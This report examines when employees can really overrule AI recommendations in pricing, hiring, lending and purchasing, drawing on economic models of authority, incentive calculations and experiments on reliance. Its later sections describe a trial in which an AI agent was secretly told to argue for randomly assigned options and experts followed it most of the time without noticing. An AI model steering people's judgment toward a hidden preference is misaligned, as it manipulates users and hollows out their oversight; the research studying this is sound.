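# Who can overrule an AI recommendation in a firm: authority, information and incentives in pricing, staffing, credit and supplier decisions

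## What overruling an AI recommendation requires

Many firms use AI systems to recommend prices, job candidates, work shifts, loan decisions and supplier orders, but leave the final decision to an employee. Managers and regulators often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". Its value as a safeguard depends on whether the employee can refuse a recommendation that she thinks is wrong. A recommendation is a decision proposed by an AI system, which a person may accept, change or reject. The person who receives it is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from it is an override.

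A bank's loan officer might want to approve a $40,000 loan to a bakery after the credit model has returned "decline". The model did so because the bakery's takings fell by half last spring, but the officer knows that the city had closed the road for sewer works until June. To approve the loan, she needs rules that let her overrule the model, a manager who will back her when she does, and software that lets her enter the approval. She must also know about the roadworks, or have the time and the records to find out why takings fell. Finally, she needs a reason to make the effort, since clicking "decline" takes a second and nobody will ask her about it afterwards.

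### Recommendations, defaults and automated decisions

What overruling requires depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. With a recommendation in the strict sense, the application waits in her queue until she acts, so it is delayed if she is ill, busy or unsure. A default takes effect at a set time unless somebody stops it, so the same inaction lets it through. For example, a retailer's system may post new shelf prices at six in the morning unless the store manager blocked them the night before. In a fully automated decision, no person looks at the individual case, and staff can only change the rules beforehand or repair the damage later.

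In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that people may treat a recommendation as a default even when it is formally only advice, because departing from it has a downside for them. Their examples are a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment of a defendant and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from the recommended procedure. A loan officer who must explain her decision only when she disagrees with the model is in much the same position.

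Ranked lists cause a different problem. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both approve the final decision, but only after the software has filtered and ordered the options. The article is an opinion piece and presents no measurements. If, for example, the software shortlists 10 of 200 applicants, the recruiter can reject any of the 10, but unless she can open the full list, the rejection of the other 190 is automated.

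Firms also move tools from one category to another. In pricing, Fortune (2026) describes a shift from AI as a "copilot" to AI that decides on the company's behalf, and warns that pricing policy may change without leaders debating it. Once prices go out automatically, a person can still reject some of them in advance by setting limits, such as a price floor. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies how an analyst can use her own knowledge to set such limits on an algorithm's output.

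### Standing, information and incentive

The loan officer needs three things to overrule a recommendation: standing, information and incentive. Standing is the right to refuse a recommendation and enough backing in the organisation to use that right. Economists call the written right formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Information means relevant facts that the person has and the system lacks (private information), or a way to check the system's output. Incentive is a reason to make the effort and bear the risk of being wrong. A person with only two of the three can still be unable to refuse.

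Suppose a shift manager in a warehouse receives a roster that puts two trainees alone on the night shift. The scheduling system lists them as qualified because they finished an online course. She knows they aren't ready to work alone, and she will have to answer for any accident. The software lets her swap workers, but the regional office restores the original roster every evening to keep labour costs on target. She has the information and the incentive to overrule the system, but not the authority to make her changes last.

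*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower the score. The hiring manager is free to ignore the score, but if she sees only the number, she cannot tell whether a weak answer or a bad microphone lowered it. She also has a warning tool that shows the audio quality and the transcript's error rate. It helps her see when to distrust the score and listen to the recording herself, although it gives her no private information about the applicant.

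Private information matters most when it is hard to enter into the model. Ningyuan Chen gives a pricing example on a page of the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. An algorithm that lacks competitors' current prices sets a price as if the shop had no rivals, and that price is too high. Staff can collect rivals' prices and type them in, but someone must also program how much weight those prices get. Until then, the store can best use what its staff know by letting them override the algorithm's price.

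People who are allowed to overrule a recommendation may still have no incentive to do so. Suppose a supermarket buyer can change any order quantity and has heard that a supplier's drivers are about to strike. If she orders extra and the strike is called off, the surplus stock is recorded under her name. If she accepts the system's figure and the shelves go empty, the shortage is recorded as forecast error. So she accepts the figure. Gaube and colleagues mention that one way firms undermine their own oversight is by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. The World Economic Forum article similarly warns that oversight becomes ceremonial where managers must defend every departure from the algorithm.

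### Who sits around the decision

The reviewer's job title varies with the decision, and so do the facts that she is likely to hold.

| Decision | Usual reviewer | What the reviewer may know | What an override looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Pricing analyst or store manager | A rival's sale across the road; damaged stock | Keeping the old price or entering another |
| Hire or shift | Recruiter or shift manager | A career break; who works badly together | Interviewing a low-ranked applicant; swapping workers |
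| Loan | Loan officer or underwriter | Why income fell; a document missing from the file | Approving a "decline", refusing an "approve", changing the terms |
| Order or supplier | Buyer | A supplier's production trouble; a planned promotion | Changing the quantity or the supplier |

Where the table gives two titles, one person often has the information and another has the authority to act on it. A store manager can see the competing shop across the road but may have no right to change a price. The pricing analyst at head office has that right but handles several thousand products and can't see the competing shop. In lending, the loan officer usually meets the customer, but the underwriter, who assesses the risk, often makes the final decision on a difficult application. An override in these cases requires both people and a reliable way for them to communicate.

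All of these reviewers deal with one case at a time. Changing what the system will recommend tomorrow is a matter for others:

- The model owner is the team or vendor that builds, tunes and can change the system. It can add a data source, move the cut-off score or retrain the model.
- Where the firm has bought the system, the vendor usually controls the model itself and the design of the screen, including whether there is an override button at all. The firm's own staff may control only the settings.
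- The executive sponsor is the senior manager who pays for the system and answers for its results. The sponsor seldom touches the model but can change the targets, the staffing, the rules on who may override, and whether the firm keeps the system.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight along similar lines into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. In their hiring example, the hiring manager can set aside the score and assess one applicant herself, but she can only report a fault in the evaluation module. A technician who watches the aggregate figures or a compliance officer can stop the module, and the compliance officer may also propose a fix. If neither acts on her reports, the hiring manager will have to correct the same fault for each applicant.

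The layers also create a risk that each person assumes another is watching. The hiring team found this risk between two formally designated overseers when it filled in the framework's documentation template. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are told to "review" and "double-check" while the tools for doing so hardly exist.

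### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Being able to override recommendations is useful only if the reviewer overrides the ones that are wrong. A recommendation may be right or wrong, and the reviewer may follow or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Good decision | Good advice lost |
| Recommendation is wrong | Error goes through | Error caught |

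Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lets errors through. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment, wastes good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse. It also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore find a better model's few remaining mistakes harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

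But an error can go through even when someone notices it, so it is not proof of automation bias. The shift manager in the warehouse, for example, spotted the bad roster at once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A person needs information to tell them apart, and also needs standing and incentive to act.

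Assessing a reviewer's overrides requires both the override rate and the catch rate. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Suppose that Ana and Ben each review 200 loan recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and that each overrides 20. Ana overrides 16 wrong recommendations and 4 right ones, while Ben overrides 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones. Both have an override rate of 10 percent, but Ana's catch rate is 80 percent and Ben's is 20 percent. Ana ends with 8 bad decisions, made up of the 4 wrong recommendations she missed and the 4 right ones she overrode. Ben ends with 32, and would have had only 20 if he had approved every recommendation.

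Researchers often use a narrower measure than the catch rate, called "relative self-reliance". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who kept their first decision among cases where that decision was right and the AI was wrong. The catch rate also includes cases in which the reviewer would have gone wrong unaided. A low catch rate can therefore mean that reviewers did not know the right answer or that they knew it and deferred to the AI, while low relative self-reliance points to deference. Few firms can calculate relative self-reliance, because it requires a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the AI's advice.

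A recommendation should be judged right or wrong on the facts available at the time, including those that only the reviewer had, because a sound loan sometimes defaults. If a loan officer follows a mistaken "decline" on a bakery's application, the bakery never gets a loan to repay, and the bank never learns of the mistake. Some testers therefore insert a recommendation they know is wrong, called a planted error, to see whether the reviewer stops it.

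### What research on oversight adds

Standing, information and incentive are close to the conditions that researchers have proposed for human oversight in general. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

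- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it;
- self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role requires.

Causal power overlaps with standing but also depends on whether the override physically or technically works. A manager with every right to stop a price change still fails if the stop button does not work. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", and they put environments that ignore a person's actions by default in the same class, which would include the warehouse roster. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, which helps a firm work out what to fix. If an override has no effect, the firm needs to change the software or the decision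 rights. If it works but costs the buyer her bonus, the firm needs to change how it pays her.

Epistemic access corresponds closely to information. Fitting intentions cover more than incentives, since a conscientious officer may do the right thing against her own interest, and a prejudiced one may use a working override button to mark down applicants of colour. Roles can also conflict. An HR manager who must find the best candidates may also have to watch for unfairness, and the only way to correct it may be to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Accountability may make officers more attentive because they have to explain their decisions, but an officer who must file a report after each override may stop overriding.

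Self-control, which concerns attention and fatigue, has no counterpart among the three conditions. Someone who approves correct recommendations all day will let her mind wander, even if she has the right to overrule them and is paid well. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, a bank blames the wrong person when it blames its loan officer for a decision she had no means of changing.

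*Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on this work and breaks the conditions into smaller steps. For information, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant signs are available, and whether the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. The hiring manager's warning tool addresses only the first of these. For action, they separate the overseer's capability (her permissions, skills and willingness) from the feasibility of intervening, which includes how often it is needed and how much effort, expense or reputational damage it involves. A ten-minute override is manageable once a week, but forty a day would fill most of a shift.

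Both frameworks are conceptual and are best read as lists of places where a refusal can fail. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it revealed gaps in responsibility. They did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

Time is the most practical item on those lists. A pricing analyst with 300 recommendations and one hour has twelve seconds for each, enough to notice a misplaced decimal point but not to check a competitor's website. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure first limits what the overseer can know and, in extreme cases, what she can do, because the chance to intervene passes before she can act. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, makes it a basic requirement that a reviewer have both the permission and the practical power to act on her own judgment within the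 time available.

A reviewer who meets these conditions can later stop meeting them. *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper by Arthur Sidney, who argues that people must keep the capacity to intervene as systems and vendors change. Sidney uses the term "authority drift" for cases where practical decision power gradually shifts to AI systems or outside providers without anyone explicitly deciding that it should. This could happen at the bakery's bank without any change to the lending policy. If the bank doubled the number of files per officer, the officers might stop visiting customers, and nobody at the bank would know the next time the city closed a road.

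## What economic models say about who really decides

Economists were studying the gap between the right to decide and control over the decision long before firms used AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this gap, and later work applies the model to AI. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose. The model shows why a person who could refuse a proposal may be right to accept it.

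### Why a manager follows a better-informed subordinate

The model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager. The principal holds formal authority, and the agent looks for a project and proposes it to her. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical to anyone who has not studied them. One gives the principal her highest profit, B, and one gives the agent his highest private benefit, b, which might be a better career or less work. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing without information.

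The principal's and the agent's interests partly overlap. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal receives on average a fraction α of B. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent receives on average a fraction β of b. When α is close to 1, the principal loses little if the agent's favourite goes ahead instead of her own.

Both then choose how hard to study the projects. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further step takes more effort than the last. After the agent has reported, there are three possible outcomes:

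- The principal knows the payoffs. She picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed.
- Only the agent knows the payoffs. He proposes his favourite, and she accepts it.
- Neither knows the payoffs, and nothing goes ahead.

When only the agent is informed, the principal knows that he has recommended the project he prefers. She accepts it because it brings her αB on average, while refusing brings her nothing. The agent then has real authority, although the principal has kept all the formal authority.

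Suppose the chief executive learns the payoffs in 20 percent of cases and the division manager in 90 percent. She decides 20 percent of cases, he in effect decides 72 percent, and nothing is done in the other 8 percent because neither knows the payoffs. If she takes on more divisions, keeps the same written powers and learns the payoffs in only 5 percent of cases, his share rises to 85.5 percent, even if he works no harder.

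The model also explains how much the principal studies. If she is informed she gets B, and if she is not she gets αB with probability e. Raising her chance of being informed is therefore worth (1 − αe)B per unit, and she stops studying when the extra effort outweighs that gain. The formula can be applied to a loan officer, as principal, and a credit model. If the credit model produces a usable answer in half of all cases, and that answer is worth half as much as the best decision, knowing the case herself is worth 0.75B to the officer. If it produces one in 98 percent of cases and the answer is worth 95 percent of the best decision, knowing the case is worth only about 0.07B. She therefore has less reason to visit the bakery as the credit model improves.

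The agent's gain from effort is (1 − E)b, because his work counts only when the principal has not informed herself. The more she interferes, the less initiative he shows. If she gives him formal authority, his gain rises to (1 − βE)b and he works harder, but she loses control. This part of the argument does not apply to software, because overruling it does not reduce its effort.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to recommendations that take effect by default. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. They also consider an agent who may start a project without approval and a principal who can stop it later at a cost. The principal steps in only when the loss from letting the project continue is larger than that cost. If reversing a price costs a store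 $300 in new labels and staff time, a manager who knows the price is wrong will still leave it in place when the error costs less than $300.

An uninformed principal can sometimes protect herself by withholding approval. In a variant of the model, one of the serious projects would lose her money, and she can refuse to approve the agent's proposal until he proves that it is a different project. This works only if she can verify his evidence. A loan officer could likewise refuse to sign off on a "decline" until she sees which figures led to it, if the system can produce them.

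The model relies on the strong assumptions that both parties know how far their interests overlap and that anyone who succeeds in studying the projects learns the payoffs perfectly. It therefore does not account for a reviewer who follows a vendor's system too readily because she overestimates how well it fits her firm's interests. The model shows that rubber-stamping can be rational but does not estimate how common the practice is, and Aghion and Tirole say that conclusive evidence would need more thorough studies.

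### Giving the final say to a person or an AI

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the principal's own study of the options with an AI. The firm, as principal, chooses whether the AI or a human employee gets the final say. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E, at no extra cost per case, and otherwise finds nothing. The employee has to make an effort to learn about the options, succeeds with probability e, and wants the option he likes best. Their examples are a truck driver who copes better with unusual roadworks but may want to drive via a friend's town for lunch, and a hiring manager who sees more than the CV but may want to discriminate.

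If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so his gain from effort is (1 − E)b. If he has the final say, he can always use what he learns, and his gain is (1 − βE)b. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he is in charge. Either way, he works less as the AI improves, because it is more likely to find something acceptable without him. Athey and colleagues describe this as the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel".

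The table shows how this affects the firm in one numerical example, with an effort cost of e²/2, b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. It gives the firm's payoff as a percentage of B.

| AI finds the best option | Employee's effort if he decides | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if he decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 100% | 90 | 90 |
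| 50% | 75% | 50% | 80 | 73 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 86 | 84 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 90 | 91 |

With these numbers, the firm should leave the employee in charge until the AI finds the best option in 87.5 percent of cases, and then give the AI the final say. A firm with an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time does worse than a firm with no AI, whoever has the final say. The example exaggerates this effect because its employee learns everything when he works alone, which few real employees do. But Athey and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in general when the employee's effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI, even if the employee and the firm want the same thing.

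In one economic model, a firm might want any of four kinds of AI. "Replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. "Augmentation" AI supports an employee who keeps the final say and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. The firm gives "unreliable" AI the final say but deliberately makes it worse than it could be, so that staff stay alert for the cases it cannot solve. "Antagonistic" AI favours options that the employee dislikes, so the employee studies each case to avoid them. In hiring or lending, using antagonistic AI would mean knowingly buying a system that gives worse recommendations, which few firms would want to justify to a regulator.

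Human effort or knowledge can also suffer in models with different set-ups. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises several of them. Lu and Tomlin found that managers may put less effort into demand forecasts once they have a prediction machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan found that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

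Firms often hope to solve the problem by getting employees to enter what they know into the system, but employees may have a reason not to share it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who helps his boss become better informed also makes her more likely to overrule him, so he withholds what he knows when their interests differ enough. A store manager who wants to keep control of her prices might likewise not enter what the shop across the road is charging.

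Athey and colleagues' results apply only partly to the reviewers in this report's examples, because their basic model assumes that the AI either gives the right recommendation or gives none. The employee decides the remaining cases and never has to catch an AI mistake. A credit model, however, usually returns a score for every application, including those it scores wrongly. The paper therefore explains why a person might stop studying cases, but not how many wrong recommendations would then go through. It also contains no data from firms.

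### When an AI agent does the analysis

In his November 2026 essay *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, the organisation scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction between formal and real authority to AI agents (quoted and discussed in Heil 2026, *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*). Foss argues that when a manager signs off on an investment, the real choice may belong to whichever employee collected the evidence and worked out what it meant. An AI agent can now be in that person's position. Foss draws on a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), in which specialists followed an agent's randomly assigned preference on 86 percent of analytical decisions.

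Foss names three conditions for real oversight. The reviewer needs the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. She needs independent judgment, meaning that she considers alternatives before adopting the agent's framing. She also needs effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve.

In the 1997 model, a principal who studies a case learns the truth about it. But a manager may study an agent's report for an afternoon and still examine only the options and measures that the agent chose, so it also matters whether the manager's information is independent of the agent. Heil gives a small example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The participants checked that an answer had sources, but not whether anyone had updated those sources in 2026, and nobody had.

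The same problem affects approvals by several people. Three departments may all recommend an investment, but if they all asked the same AI system, their agreement may rest on one set of assumptions. In simulations that accompanied the trial, an agent with no assigned preference picked the same combination of methods in 91 percent of 123 runs. Foss concludes that firms should distinguish several human approvals from several independent evaluations.

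Foss acknowledges that his comparison is limited, because AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense and following them is sometimes the right decision. The trial also had only 50 participants, and its effect was weaker on their final recommendations than on their analytical decisions. A formal model in *AI as Strategist* reaches the compatible conclusion that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is stronger. Control could therefore move to the software without any change to a firm's organisation chart.

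### What it costs to make someone check

In the models so far, reviewers make less effort as the AI improves. A firm could try to pay them to keep up their effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showing that the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm must pay to keep people vigilant, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Even where a person and an AI together would give the best result, a rational firm may delay adopting the AI, prefer a less reliable one, or let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures.

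A simplified version shows where the cost comes from. A firm pays its reviewer a bonus for each error she catches and nothing else for checking. Each check costs her c in time and effort. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a check of a wrong recommendation finds the error with probability q. One check therefore earns her the bonus with probability p × q, and it is worth her while only if

bonus ≥ c / (p × q).

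Let a check cost $2 and find 80 percent of errors.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes her check | Checks per caught error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 12.5 |
| 1% | $250 | 125 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | 1,250 |

At 50 checks a day, the reviewer in the last row would earn her bonus about once every five working weeks. If she dislikes irregular income, or if long stretches without errors make her checks less thorough, $2,500 is too little. If q fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the required bonus would double.

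The firm spends an average of $2 per check in every row. A thousand checks therefore cost $2,000, but they catch 80 errors at the highest error rate and fewer than one at the lowest. If an error costs the firm $1,000, checking every case is worth paying for at error rates of 10 and 1 percent, but not at 0.1 percent. At that rate, the firm is better off without the reviewer unless it needs her for another reason, such as a legal duty.

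Many firms can't tell which errors a reviewer caught and see only whether the final decision was right. Paying for right decisions costs far more than paying for caught errors. The payment must still be at least c/(p × q), but the firm now owes it on almost every case, including those the reviewer approved without looking. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the firm would pay about $2,500 per recommendation to get $2 worth of checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

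The formula also implies cheaper ways to get recommendations checked. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose the AI errs on 1 percent of loans, but all the errors are among the 10 percent of applicants with irregular income. The error rate in that group is 10 percent, and a bonus of $25 is enough to get those files checked. Planting errors also raises p. If the firm replaced 2 percent of recommendations with known errors and paid people for catching them, the bonus needed at a natural error rate of 0.1 percent would drop from $2,500 to about $119.

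The calculation includes only money, but some reviewers check because they are conscientious or afraid of being fired. Wharton offers no measurements to support the view that professional norms are not enough. Paying the bonus also requires someone to establish that the AI was wrong, which is seldom possible for a loan the bank never made.

### When a doubtful reviewer stays quiet

A bonus can get the reviewer to look at a case, but she may still let a recommendation through when she thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose that a mistaken override costs her L1 in blame, lost pay or trouble, and a mistaken acceptance costs her L2. Let r be her probability that the AI is wrong. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − r) × L1, since it is a mistake only if the AI was right. Accepting has an expected cost of r × L2. She does better by overriding only if

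r > L1 / (L1 + L2).

If a loan officer loses as much from wrongly overriding the AI (L1) as from wrongly following it (L2), she overrides when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If L1 is four times L2, she overrides only when she is more than 80 percent sure that the AI is wrong. She will therefore follow a recommendation to decline a loan even if she is 70 percent sure it is a mistake, although the bank would want her to overrule it if both mistakes cost the bank the same. If L2 is four times L1, the threshold drops to 20 percent and she will reject many correct recommendations.

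L1 can be larger than L2 for ordinary reasons. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith, which describes institutions that require justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. L1 can also be larger because the bank discovers one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose that it notices every bad loan she approves against the model's advice, but only one in ten of the mistaken declines she makes by following it. Even if the bank blames her equally for each mistake it discovers, her expected L2 is a tenth of L1 and her threshold is 91 percent.

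Paperwork raises the threshold further. If an override means extra work that is as bad for her as a loss of k, whether or not the override is right, the condition becomes r > (L1 + k)/(L1 + L2). Once k is as large as L2, the threshold reaches 100 percent. She will then accept a recommendation she knows is wrong, because filling in the form is at least as bad for her as the blame for letting it through.

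A high threshold matters more when the AI is good. Suppose a reviewer's quick look raises doubts about 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, a recommendation she doubts has a 64 percent chance of being wrong. If it errs in 1 percent, the chance is only 14 percent, and she should usually accept even when nobody would blame her for refusing. But if she has strong private information, which still casts doubt on 80 percent of wrong recommendations but on only one right one in a thousand, the chance is 89 percent even with the better AI. The loan officer who knows about the roadworks may have information this strong, but a colleague with only a bad feeling about the file does not.

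This calculation covers one person and one case, and it assumes she weighs expected losses accurately. L1 and L2 are hard to observe because they depend largely on what she expects her manager to think. Experiments would have to test whether people really receive more blame for overriding an AI than for following it. Smith's essay raises a longer-term concern that the threshold leaves out. Even if each decision to defer is sensible, a career of deferring may erode the judgment a person needs when she should refuse.

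### Overrides that change what the algorithm learns

In the discussion so far, an override affects only the case under review. But pricing algorithms often learn from sales, so a manager who changes a price also changes the data behind later recommendations. Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang study this effect in a model where an AI recommends prices and a manager may accept or override them. CRA, a consultancy where Cohen works, summarises the model in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026).

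Suppose a shop's algorithm recommends $10 for a bag of coffee, and the shop sells 100 bags a week at that price. The algorithm has no sales data at $12. If a manager who knows the neighbourhood tries $12 and sells 90 bags, weekly revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080, and the algorithm gets a new observation to learn from. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would not have discovered this, and the algorithm would still have no data at $12.

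Overrides can also mislead the algorithm. If the manager raised the price because of a street festival that is missing from the data, the algorithm may treat the strong sales as evidence that customers will pay $12 every week. A manager who always prices too low can leave the algorithm with little evidence about demand at high prices.

Chen, Cohen and their co-authors find that a manager and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the manager's judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning, without being so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's value. The timing of overrides matters most. Early overrides help by improving what the algorithm learns, while later ones help most when they correct its errors.

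This gives a firm a reason to keep allowing overrides when a system is new, even if some of them lose money in the short term. It also makes it harder to judge a manager by comparing her price with the recommended one, because part of the benefit of a good override comes later, through better recommendations. A firm that counted only the immediate result would credit that improvement to the algorithm rather than the manager.

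The result depends on the algorithm continuing to update from the outcomes of overridden prices. A credit model that a bank retrains once a year learns slowly from overrides, and it doesn't learn from them at all if the bank leaves overridden cases out of the training data. A retailer also can't use the economic model to determine whether its managers' judgment is distinct and unbiased enough to help. For that, it needs to compare profits with and without overrides, which field experiments can measure.

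## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice

Experiments can test the assumptions that economic models make about how reviewers respond to good advice, pay and blame. Researchers give people the same task, randomly assign the advice each person receives, and compare their decisions. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the advice.

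Participants in these experiments can usually reject the AI's advice with a click, and no manager will ask them why, so they have more freedom to refuse than most loan officers or store managers. When they follow bad or arbitrary advice, the cause must be what they know or how much effort they make.

### Analysts who were free to disagree with their agent

Firms that use AI agents tend to assume that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tested this assumption in the trial that Foss cites in his essay on AI agents. Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes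 and runs computer code, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
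| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, with an adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| What to recommend | Roll the programme out | Discontinue it |

These choices can reverse the answer. Suppose a farm harvests 5 tonnes per hectare and spends $500 per hectare, and the programme raises the harvest to 5.5 tonnes and the spending to $600. Yield per hectare rises by 10 percent, but yield per $100 falls from 1 tonne to about 0.92, so two analysts could calculate correctly and still disagree about the programme. A buyer who uses an agent to compare suppliers faces similar choices, such as whether to compare unit prices or to include the cost of late deliveries.

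A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option, but to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly favoured the other option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, no participant suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its view.

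On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip set which option the agent favored, so participants who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. A better measure of its influence is that participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favored it than when it favored the other. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip settled 72 percent of the decisions. The other 28 percent would have come out the same either way, and half of them matched the agent's side by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86 percent.

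The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had made no difference, a result at least this strong would have appeared in about 7 of 100 trials. The lean also raised the share of people who recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate by 23 points, but this was not significant either (p = 0.110). Each participant made only one final recommendation, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

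The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the leans on the four analytical decisions to predict whether a participant would recommend rolling out the programme or ending it. They were right 82 percent of the time, against 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The 82 percent is a rough figure, because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants for each. But it fits the farm example, in which the choice of measure largely determines the recommendation. An executive who reads only the last page of such an analysis could reject the recommendation without learning that someone had chosen between two measures.

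The agent made a good case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 39 percent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick. The agent did not need to deceive anyone, and a reviewer looking for mistakes in the finished analysis would have found nothing wrong with either option.

### Opinions formed before the advice

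Reviewers are often advised to form their own view before they see the AI's. The trial offers some evidence on this, because some participants had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them. They switched to the agent's side 60 percent of the time. An agent that leaned against their view made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch than one that leaned towards it.

So an earlier opinion gave some protection, but only 40 percent of these people held to it. The comparison with the 86 percent is also loose, because participants chose when to commit to a view, and those who committed early may have been more confident or known the method better. To measure how much committing first helps, an experimenter would have to require it of a randomly chosen half of the participants.

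In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974: the first number or proposal people see pulls their later judgments towards it. The article advises people to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent, and to ask it for the best argument against its own proposal. Both take little effort, but the trial did not test either.

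After the task, participants accurately remembered most of their decisions, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

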